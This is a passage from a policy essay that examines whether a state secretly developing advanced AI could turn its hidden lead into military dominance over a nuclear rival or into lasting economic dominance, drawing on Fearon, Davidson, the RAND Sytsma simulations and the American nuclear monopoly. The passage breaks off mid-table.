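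A stolen model also goes out of date. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, a three-month-old copy would be behind the leader's newest model by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The thief could use the copy to do its own research, and if it had as many chips as the leader and equally good researchers, it might stay only three months behind. With fewer chips, it would fall further behind unless it could keep stealing newer versions. If Kokotajlo's contacts are right, China may find it easier to steal from American companies than the United States does to steal from Chinese ones. But the United States has more chips to run whatever it steals.

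Most ways of catching up depend on knowing that a rival is ahead. Companies study one another's products and test results, and learn from a rival's success that an approach is worth pursuing. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, requires access to the better model. If the cheating state releases nothing, the complying state has nothing to imitate and no obvious reason to restart its own programme.

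A state can steal a hidden model without first suspecting a violation. Intelligence services have other reasons to break into foreign AI companies, and an agent looking for ordinary trade secrets might come across the model. The complying state would then have evidence of the cheating and possibly a copy of the weights. Foreign spies are likely to be looking inside well-known companies already, which makes them risky places to hide a model. A separate facility with no connection to outside networks would be harder to steal from but easier to notice.

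## Whether the lead could become military dominance

A state that secretly develops much better AI still has the same armed forces as before. To dominate a rival, it has to turn the AI into weapons, and both the United States and China can respond to those weapons with nuclear ones.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome both obstacles. In Situational Awareness he compares its effect to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided bombs, early stealth aircraft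 and tank sights with a longer range at night and through dust.

He thinks that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition had. This is roughly right for a lead of two or three years, which at ten times the normal speed would produce 20 to 30 years of progress. But a six-month lead would produce only five years of progress, and an army with equipment five years behind is far from helpless. For a six-month lead to match the coalition's, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than normal.

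The Gulf War also shows what weapons can do once an army has them in large numbers. The coalition's members had spent years buying their weapons and training with them. They then took five months to move their forces to the region, and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Designs alone would have given the coalition no advantage. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

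### What dominance over a nuclear power requires

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons removed that step, so even a state that is losing a war can destroy the winner's cities. Fearon builds on this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), with the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make the same point about Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times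 the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A state fighting for its survival should be willing to accept a very high risk.

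To dominate a nuclear-armed state, the leader in AI has to remove that state's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack. The leader could destroy the weapons before anyone fires them, stop the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Any of these would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival's weapons are spread over 100 submarines, trucks and aircraft, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average one survives, and the chance that none does is about 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that none survives, the attacker needs a 99.95 per cent chance against each. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. These figures apply only if each failure is independent, but one mistake, such as trusting a sensor that the rival has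 learned to fool, could leave dozens of weapons intact.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect an attack has to be. Most academics think that if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long been based on "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that expected to gain permanent control of the world might accept losses no government has accepted before, so a few surviving missiles might not deter it.

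### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. To find them, AI would have to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes, and it would need far more sensors than anyone has now. Winter-Levy expects that covering the oceans would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which can't stay out for long, and that some sensors would have to go into waters where the rival could sabotage them.

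A navy that knows its submarines are being hunted can respond in many ways, such as jamming the enemy's sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its boats close to home and guarding them with its own sensors. Fearon relays a suggestion that missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is much better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search this material and greatly shrink the area an attacker would need to bombard. But the defender can counter this cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, driving at night or in cloudy weather, and driving faster.

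An attack looks extremely difficult for either possible cheating state, but somewhat less so for the United States. The United States has no mobile launchers on land, but its submarines can sail directly into the open ocean, and China would have to find them across tens of millions of square miles. The United States would have to find China's truck-mounted missile launchers and a smaller submarine fleet that tends to stay nearer China's coast.

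### Missile defence

A missile defence system against a full-scale attack would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and destroy all the warheads in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions American plans for a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 weapons. Most were drones and cruise missiles, which are far slower than intercontinental missiles, and Israel is a small country to defend. His better argument is that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If each interceptor had only an even chance of hitting, firing ten at each warhead would let through about one warhead in a thousand. But the interceptors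 would share weaknesses, so a decoy that fooled one might also fool the rest.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles underwater, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A state could also smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. Fearon asks why this could not be done across a border that drug smugglers cross every day.

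### Command posts and new weapons

An attacker might try to prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. AI could help it track mobile command posts, command aircraft and early-warning satellites. But American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Retaliation might also follow even if the leaders could not order it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

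Aschenbrenner also imagines weapons that don't yet exist, such as millions of mouse-sized drones that sneak into enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. Goldstein and Salib, in a 2025 commentary for LawAI, think he could be right but suggest that nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant. For example, the drones could not easily reach a submarine at sea. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between a state that alone has superintelligence and the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison should reassure the leader less than it seems to, because the Spaniards relied on tens of thousands of local allies and had the accidental help of smallpox.

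Earlier programmes give a rough idea of how long each route might take, and of how much a rival would notice:

| Route | Comparable American programme | What a rival might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Seabed microphones: first trials in 1951, stations in two oceans by 1958 | Sensors and drones across the oceans |
| Finding mobile launchers | First spy satellites: approved in 1958, first success in 1960 | Very little, if existing satellites are good enough |
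| Missile defence | Homeland defence: announced in 1983, first interceptors in 2004 | Factories, radars and launch sites |
| Attacking command systems | Anti-satellite missile: contract in 1979, first satellite destroyed in 1985 | Tests in orbit |
| Inventing a new weapon | Atomic bomb: full-scale project from 1942, first test in 1945 | Depends on the weapon |

Finding mobile launchers is the only route discussed here that a state might follow mostly with its existing equipment and better software. Winter-Levy notes that a rival might never know such a breakthrough had occurred.

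### Fearon's reply and the best answer to it

Fearon concludes that none of this would let a state with AGI safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He includes superintelligence in "AGI", but he objects to arguments in which AI gets a new power every time someone thinks of a defence. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he says, no policy can protect against it, and nobody could trust even their own government with it. He therefore suggests some limits on what AI can do. It can't predict a coin toss in a closed room, so a general who picks a plan by tossing coins can surprise it. It also can't predict the outcome of a long chain of events when most of the relevant information is unavailable.

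A disarming strike is a chain of thousands of steps that all have to go right the first time, and no one can rehearse them against the real target. The attacker can simulate the strike but can't check whether the simulation's assumptions are true. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy doubts that he would go that far himself. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI knew with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would believe it enough to attack.

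Fearon accepts that AI could matter a great deal in smaller wars. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. He makes one large exception to his argument. If AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders or officers, he isn't sure what anyone could do about it.

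Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They mention the view that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This argument is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but it does not help decide whether the probability is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

A more damaging answer is that many of Fearon's countermeasures work only if the defender knows it needs them and can finish them before the attack. A complying state deceived by a hidden lead may not know it needs them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt, there could be dangerous periods in which a nuclear force is vulnerable, and that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Even then, they expect the leader's own armed forces to need time to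 test the new methods and rewrite their plans. During such a period, the complying state would have to rely on the defences it already has, including submarines on patrol, isolated communications and standing orders to retaliate. Those defences are strong today, but nobody has tested them against anything like superintelligence.

Deterrence can also fail because a leader wrongly believes an attack will work. Alnajar, reviewing a 2026 book on the geopolitics of AI, reports that Jacquelyn Schneider concluded from experiments and wargames that overconfidence and anger are much more likely than fear to make leaders strike first. A government advised by an AI that has been right about everything else might also trust it about whether an attack would work. The complying state would suffer terribly in such a war, even though the attacker would not achieve dominance.

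A state that pledges to restrain AI can still protect itself against these dangers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparing to withstand a rival's lead by making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the rival's AI-enabled forces. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, likewise recommends using AI to support deception, resistance to cyberattack and large numbers of weapons. Decoys and extra submarine patrols would be useful whether or not the rival is cheating.

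### From designs to armed forces

Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, four for research and design and six for building, testing and training. If AI eliminated the first four years, the weapon would still take six. To get it in one year, the state would also have to do everything else six times faster. Aschenbrenner expects robots to make that possible, but they would first have to exist in large numbers. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit of AI may go to whoever uses it to improve weapons production, which means reorganising companies, ministries and armed services whose members want different things. Rendall and colleagues cite Paul Scharre's 2026 chapter "The AGI Moment" for a similar concern. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier work on using AI in nuclear command, in which they found both opportunities and risks.

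The history of electricity gives some idea of the delay. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and depend on changes in other technologies. Factories gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their power systems. The main inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, but military uses of electricity were still spreading between the world wars.

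Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but it had too little electrical industry to exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

A state that hides its best model can't spread it through its factories, shipyards and engineering firms without revealing it to thousands of people, so the state loses much of the industrial support that Ding and Dafoe consider essential. It could reserve the model for a few weapons projects, but then it would be using AI much more narrowly than countries came to use electricity.

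The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or train its engineers, while advanced AI might do both. The United States and China also have large industries to build on, so neither is in Russia's position. China may be better placed than the United States to turn designs into weapons. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, says that in the last decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and that China is better at building things.

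### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because they need little manufacturing. A state can copy an attack program immediately, run it on chips it already has and keep it hidden until it is needed.

Governments have nevertheless achieved less with cyberattacks than strategists expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons. Attackers can't reliably predict an attack's effects, must work within complicated secrecy rules, and have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly by removing the shortage of experts. A state whose secret model could do the work of thousands of skilled hackers might therefore attack power grids, ports and military supply systems at the same time, whereas today it could attack only a few such targets at once.

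Better AI does not easily remove the uncertainty about a cyberattack's effects. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation could even add to it when an attacker needs a particular result from a particular system, so AI would change state operations less than those of other hackers. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by contrast, warns that AI may help attackers more than defenders. A complying state would at least have some AI of its own for defence. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI agents of April 2026 had already made hacking much more accessible, even to people without expertise. The secret model's advantage depends on how much better it is than those agents.

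Nuclear command networks are a much harder target than ports or power grids. An attacker can't test its program on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The program also has to stay inside the network undetected for a long time. Even if it works, it probably only delays retaliation, so the attacker still has to destroy the weapons before the defenders regain control. Fearon suggests that defenders could physically isolate these networks more strictly and use printed tables of random codes.

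He is less confident about conventional forces. If one side could fix all its own weaknesses and shut down the other side's communications, sensors and targeting, he thinks its armies might gain a great deal, at least for a short time, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic. Such an attack is probably the fastest way for a hidden AI lead to produce a military victory, since the attacker could use existing ships and aircraft against a temporarily blind rival. But the rival would still have its nuclear weapons, and the attacker could not be sure it wouldn't use them.

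### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. This monopoly is the closest precedent for a secret project that gives one state a weapon no one else has. It fell far short of military dominance, even though the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. It may also have given American leaders the confidence to send most of their soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe. But it did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United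 States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but relied on a long airlift to supply the city until the blockade ended.

One reason was limited production, as the United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and few aircraft that could carry them. Winter-Levy says American leaders also had political reasons, since they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, did not want another war and did not want to be seen as the aggressor. A less scrupulous government might have used the monopoly more aggressively, though it would still have had few bombs.

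Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need 15 to 20 years. Just before the first Soviet test in 1949, American intelligence still thought 1953 was the most likely date. A state that depends on a secret lead may be just as wrong about how long that lead will last.

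### A weapon that nobody knows about

A weapon can't deter or coerce a government that has never heard of it. The Soviet Union did not publicly announce Perimeter when it put the system into service in the 1980s, so any Americans who didn't know about it had no extra reason to avoid an attack. To use a secret weapon as a threat, a state has to reveal it, and the other side can then respond.

The atomic bomb shows how this happens. Stalin's spies had told him about the Manhattan Project well before President Truman hinted at a new weapon in July 1945. The Soviet Union already had a small bomb project. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee with the power to make the bomb a national priority.

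A state that had learned to track every enemy submarine would have an even harder time making threats. Its rival would have little reason to believe the claim without proof. The state could prove it by listing the submarines' positions, but the rival could then move them, look for whatever had given them away and send more to sea. The United States had a partial advantage of this kind in the Cold War, when it was better at following Soviet submarines than most people realised. This advantage depended on the Soviet navy being slow to react. John Walker, an American sailor who began selling secrets to Moscow in the late 1960s, is widely thought to have helped the Soviet Union learn how vulnerable its submarines were, and later Soviet boats were much quieter.

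Cyber weapons lose their value even faster. If a state shuts down one power station to show what it can do, its rival will search every similar station for the same weakness. If the state reveals the secret AI model itself, it admits to breaking the pledge, which frees the other side to restart its own programme.

Secrecy is much more useful for a surprise attack than for blackmail. The United States had a squadron of F-117 stealth aircraft ready for combat in 1983, did not admit that they existed until 1988, and later used them very effectively against Iraq. But against a nuclear power, surprise is useful only to a government willing to risk its cities on an untested plan. A more cautious government would wait until its advantage no longer depended on surprise. By then it would need large numbers of sensors, interceptors and robot factories, and its rival could watch by satellite as it built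 them.

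## Whether the lead could become economic dominance

A government afraid to attack a nuclear power could still hope to outgrow it. If its economy became many times larger than all others combined, it could outspend them on research, weapons and everything else. Tom Davidson explains how this might happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the argument speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

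The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. Most economies had grown at similar slow rates for centuries before it took a few countries far ahead of the rest, which historians call the Great Divergence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will cause another. It collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, which range from about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years.

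Gains of that size would not let any country dominate the others. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If AI raised American output by 45 per cent and left other countries' output unchanged, the American share would rise to about a third. But these estimates assume AI replaces only part of human labour. The Council of Economic Advisers also cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines that can do every human task make the economy grow by 45 per cent a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply American output about 41-fold. If the rest of the world didn't grow, the American share would reach about 93 per cent.

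The Council treats this second case as outside its scope, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth much. So the argument for economic dominance depends on AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work.

### How a larger economy could pull away

Today a country can't use its output to buy more workers, except by attracting them from elsewhere. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its output on more artificial labour, which would produce more output, so growth would keep accelerating. Davidson argues that the country with the largest economy would then also grow fastest.

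For example, suppose one country produces 60 units a year and another produces 40. If both grow at 5 per cent a year, the larger one keeps 60 per cent of the total for ever. Now suppose that each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, so that the larger one starts at 6 per cent a year and the smaller one at 4 per cent. Davidson's formula for this kind of growth is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

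where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant, here 0.001.

| Year | Larger country's share if both grow at 5% | Larger country's output if growth accelerates | Smaller country's output if growth accelerates | Larger country's share if growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 60% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
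| 16 | 60% | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The larger country's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first ten years and by 24 in the next six. By year 15 its economy is growing by 60 per cent a year, and the formula gives infinite output before year 17, so something would have to stop the acceleration. Davidson thinks one country could end up with nearly all the world's output only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology would let output double within weeks.

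In this example, the smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, about eight years behind. If the larger economy stops growing because it has reached the limits of technology, the smaller one can reach them eight years later, and the gap closes. The leader therefore has to make its advantage permanent while it is still ahead.

Davidson's other argument is that it might do that by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the energy and materials in the solar system would have resources that no rival on Earth could match. If countries took shares in proportion to their GDP, one with 90 per cent of world output would keep 90 per cent for good, but if the first to arrive could take everything, even a country with 60 per cent might end up with nearly all of it. Davidson doesn't know which is more likely.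 The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty in space but lets them use it, and a state that had just broken a pledge on AI might not respect the treaty.

### Trade, suppliers and factories abroad

The example ignores trade. If several countries trade freely, their combined size determines how fast they grow. A United States with 25 per cent of world output would fall behind a trading bloc that had the other 75 per cent and equally good AI. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

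Davidson thinks the United States alone could come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar increase would take the American share to about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of about 73 per cent. Britain started from a small share and took generations to achieve its increase. China could also pass 50 per cent if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

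Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading with the Netherlands, it would have to work out for itself how to build them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. But the losses might not be equal, and if a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount.

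Davidson expects the leader to avoid suddenly breaking off trade, either by reducing trade gradually or by using its strong position to negotiate better terms. A temporary loss might also seem minor if the economy was doubling every year.

He thinks the hardest objection to answer is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that other countries had developed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Companies that sell chips, phones or robots abroad can't stop foreign engineers from taking them apart.

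If the leader alone had superhuman AI, a copied robot, like a stolen model, might be badly out of date by the time the follower's human engineers finished it. But if the follower had AI nearly as good as the leader's, or could buy the leader's, its engineers would work faster too.

Davidson expects the leader's companies to sell their AI abroad unless someone stops them. AI can supply ideas and instructions, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside any one country. An American company might earn most by having its AI show German workers how to make robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. If several American companies competed for the business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit, and the German government could tax it. This would be less of a problem for China because it is already the world's largest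 manufacturer.

Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make the United States poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese companies. Many Americans would also object to excluding other democracies. He thinks such an effort would be more likely if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could use the same approach against the United States and its allies.

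### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses a more detailed model to examine when a temporary lead in AGI becomes lasting economic dominance. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time. Such an advantage doesn't by itself allow the leader to coerce anyone, and a large enough shock could still end it.

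A companion article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, accepts that rivals eventually eroded Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. But it argues that a follower could match the leader's best AI model and still fall further behind economically if the leader used its AI more widely or had more chips to run it on.

The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

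- x, the gap in the quality of their technology
- z, the gap in deployment, or how widely they use AI in their economies
- h, the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and electricity

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The income gap, y, depends on the other three. These are the equations, in which λ and β have different meanings from those in the model of research returns:

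yearly change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

yearly change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)

yearly change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which widens the three gaps for a fixed number of months and then fades. Each λ determines how a gap changes without that head start. If λx is −0.14, followers copy the technology fast enough to halve the gap about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than followers can, so the gap keeps widening.

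The remaining terms connect the gaps. In the technology equation, β measures how much the leader learns from using AI at scale. In the deployment equation, ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use. The τ term slows deployment when it gets ahead of hardware, and is zero when z is no larger than h. In the hardware equation, μ measures how much of its extra income the leader turns into extra hardware.

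A temporary head start can become a lasting advantage by three routes:

- **Self-improving technology.** λx is above zero. Even a tiny positive value is enough to make the gap widen for ever in this model, because nothing else in the equations can stop it.
- **A deployment flywheel.** Wider use improves the technology, which encourages still wider use. If hardware is plentiful, this overcomes copying when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, so the gap widens although rivals are copying.
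- **Hardware reinvestment.** Higher income pays for more chips, which allow wider use, which improves the technology and raises income again. If hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, this requires β × μ to be greater than λx × (λh + μ). Suppose that λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05. The right side is then 0.03, so the gap widens if β is above 0.6.

Hardware shortages therefore don't always help the follower. They slow the leader at first, but they can protect its lead if it earns enough to buy the hardware it needs and the follower does not.

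### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each covered 20 years and began with a lead of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of them ("fast capital") and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Capital | Gap eventually closes | Gap keeps widening but is below 100-fold in year 20 | Income gap reaches 100-fold by year 20 |
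|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap eventually closes in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start hardly affects whether it does. A longer head start mainly makes the gap larger in the runs where it widens. A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader's economy has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

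The runs in the fourth column all count as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still widening. But after 20 years, the leader's income in those runs is on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. If a hidden lead produced a gap like that, the complying state would have suffered a substantial loss, but it would have had two decades to respond and would be far from subjugated.

Self-improving technology is present in 96 per cent of the runs that reach a 100-fold gap. Hardware reinvestment accounts for about 4 per cent, and the deployment flywheel for two runs out of 2,024. The flywheel is rare partly because expanding deployment is usually limited by a shortage of hardware, after which reinvestment becomes the main driver. The gap takes about ten years on average to reach 100-fold with self-improving technology, and the other routes tend to take longer.

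Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader once the income gap had reached 5-fold. The more effective policy, "full-stack denial", combined tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and new infrastructure. Its strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8 per cent of cases without self-improving technology, but in only 11.5 per cent of cases with it. A milder policy, which limited the leader's sales to other countries, prevented a 100-fold gap in at most 19.3 per cent of cases without the technology and 0.8 per cent with it.

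Denial worked better when it started earlier, and strong denial at an early stage prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in the cases with self-improving technology. But the model doesn't cover how a country with a fifth of its rival's income would carry out such a policy. The United States and its allies could restrict the chips and chip-making machines that China needs, and China could withhold the rare earths it processes for much of the world. Each side would have more leverage before its rival had found other suppliers.

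### How much the percentages mean

The 45.8 and 62.0 per cent figures depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. The simulations draw it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs use a positive value, which assumes that AI progress is self-reinforcing. That assumption is one of the main points in dispute, and the earlier evidence on returns to research doesn't settle it. Because the percentages reflect the chosen ranges, they aren't probabilities that one country will dominate the other.

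The published counts make it possible to separate the two cases. If the draws split exactly five to three, the outcomes were roughly as follows, averaged over all the head starts and both kinds of capital:

| Outcome | Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap eventually closes | 0% | 56% |
| Gap keeps widening but is below 100-fold in year 20 | 22% | 38% |
| Income gap reaches 100-fold by year 20 | 78% | 5% |

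Combining these columns with a 20 per cent probability of self-reinforcement lowers the chance of a 100-fold gap to about 20 per cent. A 5 per cent probability lowers it to about 9 per cent. Both figures still depend on the model's other assumptions, including the ranges of 0 to 1 for β and ρ, for which Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent.

The top of the range for λx, 0.5, is also very high. Because x is a logarithm, this value turns a 10 per cent lead in technology into a 3-fold lead after five years and a lead of more than a million-fold after ten. Sytsma derives it from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress if only the leader had automated it. Sytsma uses a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying by rivals.

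That calculation seems to give a speed, with the technology gap growing by about 0.5 a year, but the model multiplies 0.5 by the size of the gap, x, to get the speed. The two speeds are equal only when x is 1, which means that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 100 times as good, the ratio in the model grows at a rate of tenfold a year, far faster than the original estimate implies. A steady 0.5 a year would still produce a 100-fold technology gap in about nine years, but only if the follower failed to automate its own research in that time.

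The poor results of late denial also reflect how Sytsma defined the policy. Even the strongest version lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx of 0.3 falls to 0.24 and the technology gap keeps widening by itself. A policy that shut down the leader's data centres, or a theft that gave the follower the leader's model, would have a much larger effect.

Several other assumptions affect the results:

- **AI can replace human labour perfectly.** If some tasks still needed people, extra AI would add less to output at first. Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage could still develop, but that its timing and size would probably change.
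- **The leader keeps control of its AI.** The model has no accidents, misuse or systems that pursue goals of their own.
- **There are no alliances or political responses.** Other countries don't join the follower, cut off the leader's trade or threaten it.
- **Each economy makes a single product.** The model leaves out specialised suppliers such as ASML, and the two sides don't trade goods with each other.
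- **The parameters never change.** Copying doesn't become more intense as the gap grows, and technology never reaches a limit. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a gap that widens for ever in the model could settle at a very large but finite size.

Most of these assumptions favour the leader, though some could help or hurt it. Immigration, for instance, might bring the leader more talented workers as it became richer.

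### Which routes are open to a hidden lead

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma considers a leader that has to hide its AI, so any conclusion about a hidden lead is an inference from their work. It follows fairly directly from Sytsma's equations. If the cheating state doesn't use its best AI in the economy, that AI creates no deployment gap and earns no extra income. The terms for learning from use and reinvesting income disappear, which leaves

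yearly change in x = φ + λx × x

The lead can then grow in only two ways. The term φ stands for the progress that the cheating state makes while its rival keeps the pledge, so it continues for as long as the deception works, instead of fading after a few months. The term λx × x makes the lead accelerate, but only if the technology improves itself. Suppose that φ is 0.5, the middle of Sytsma's range, and that the two states start level:

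| λx | Cheating state's technology after one year | After three years |
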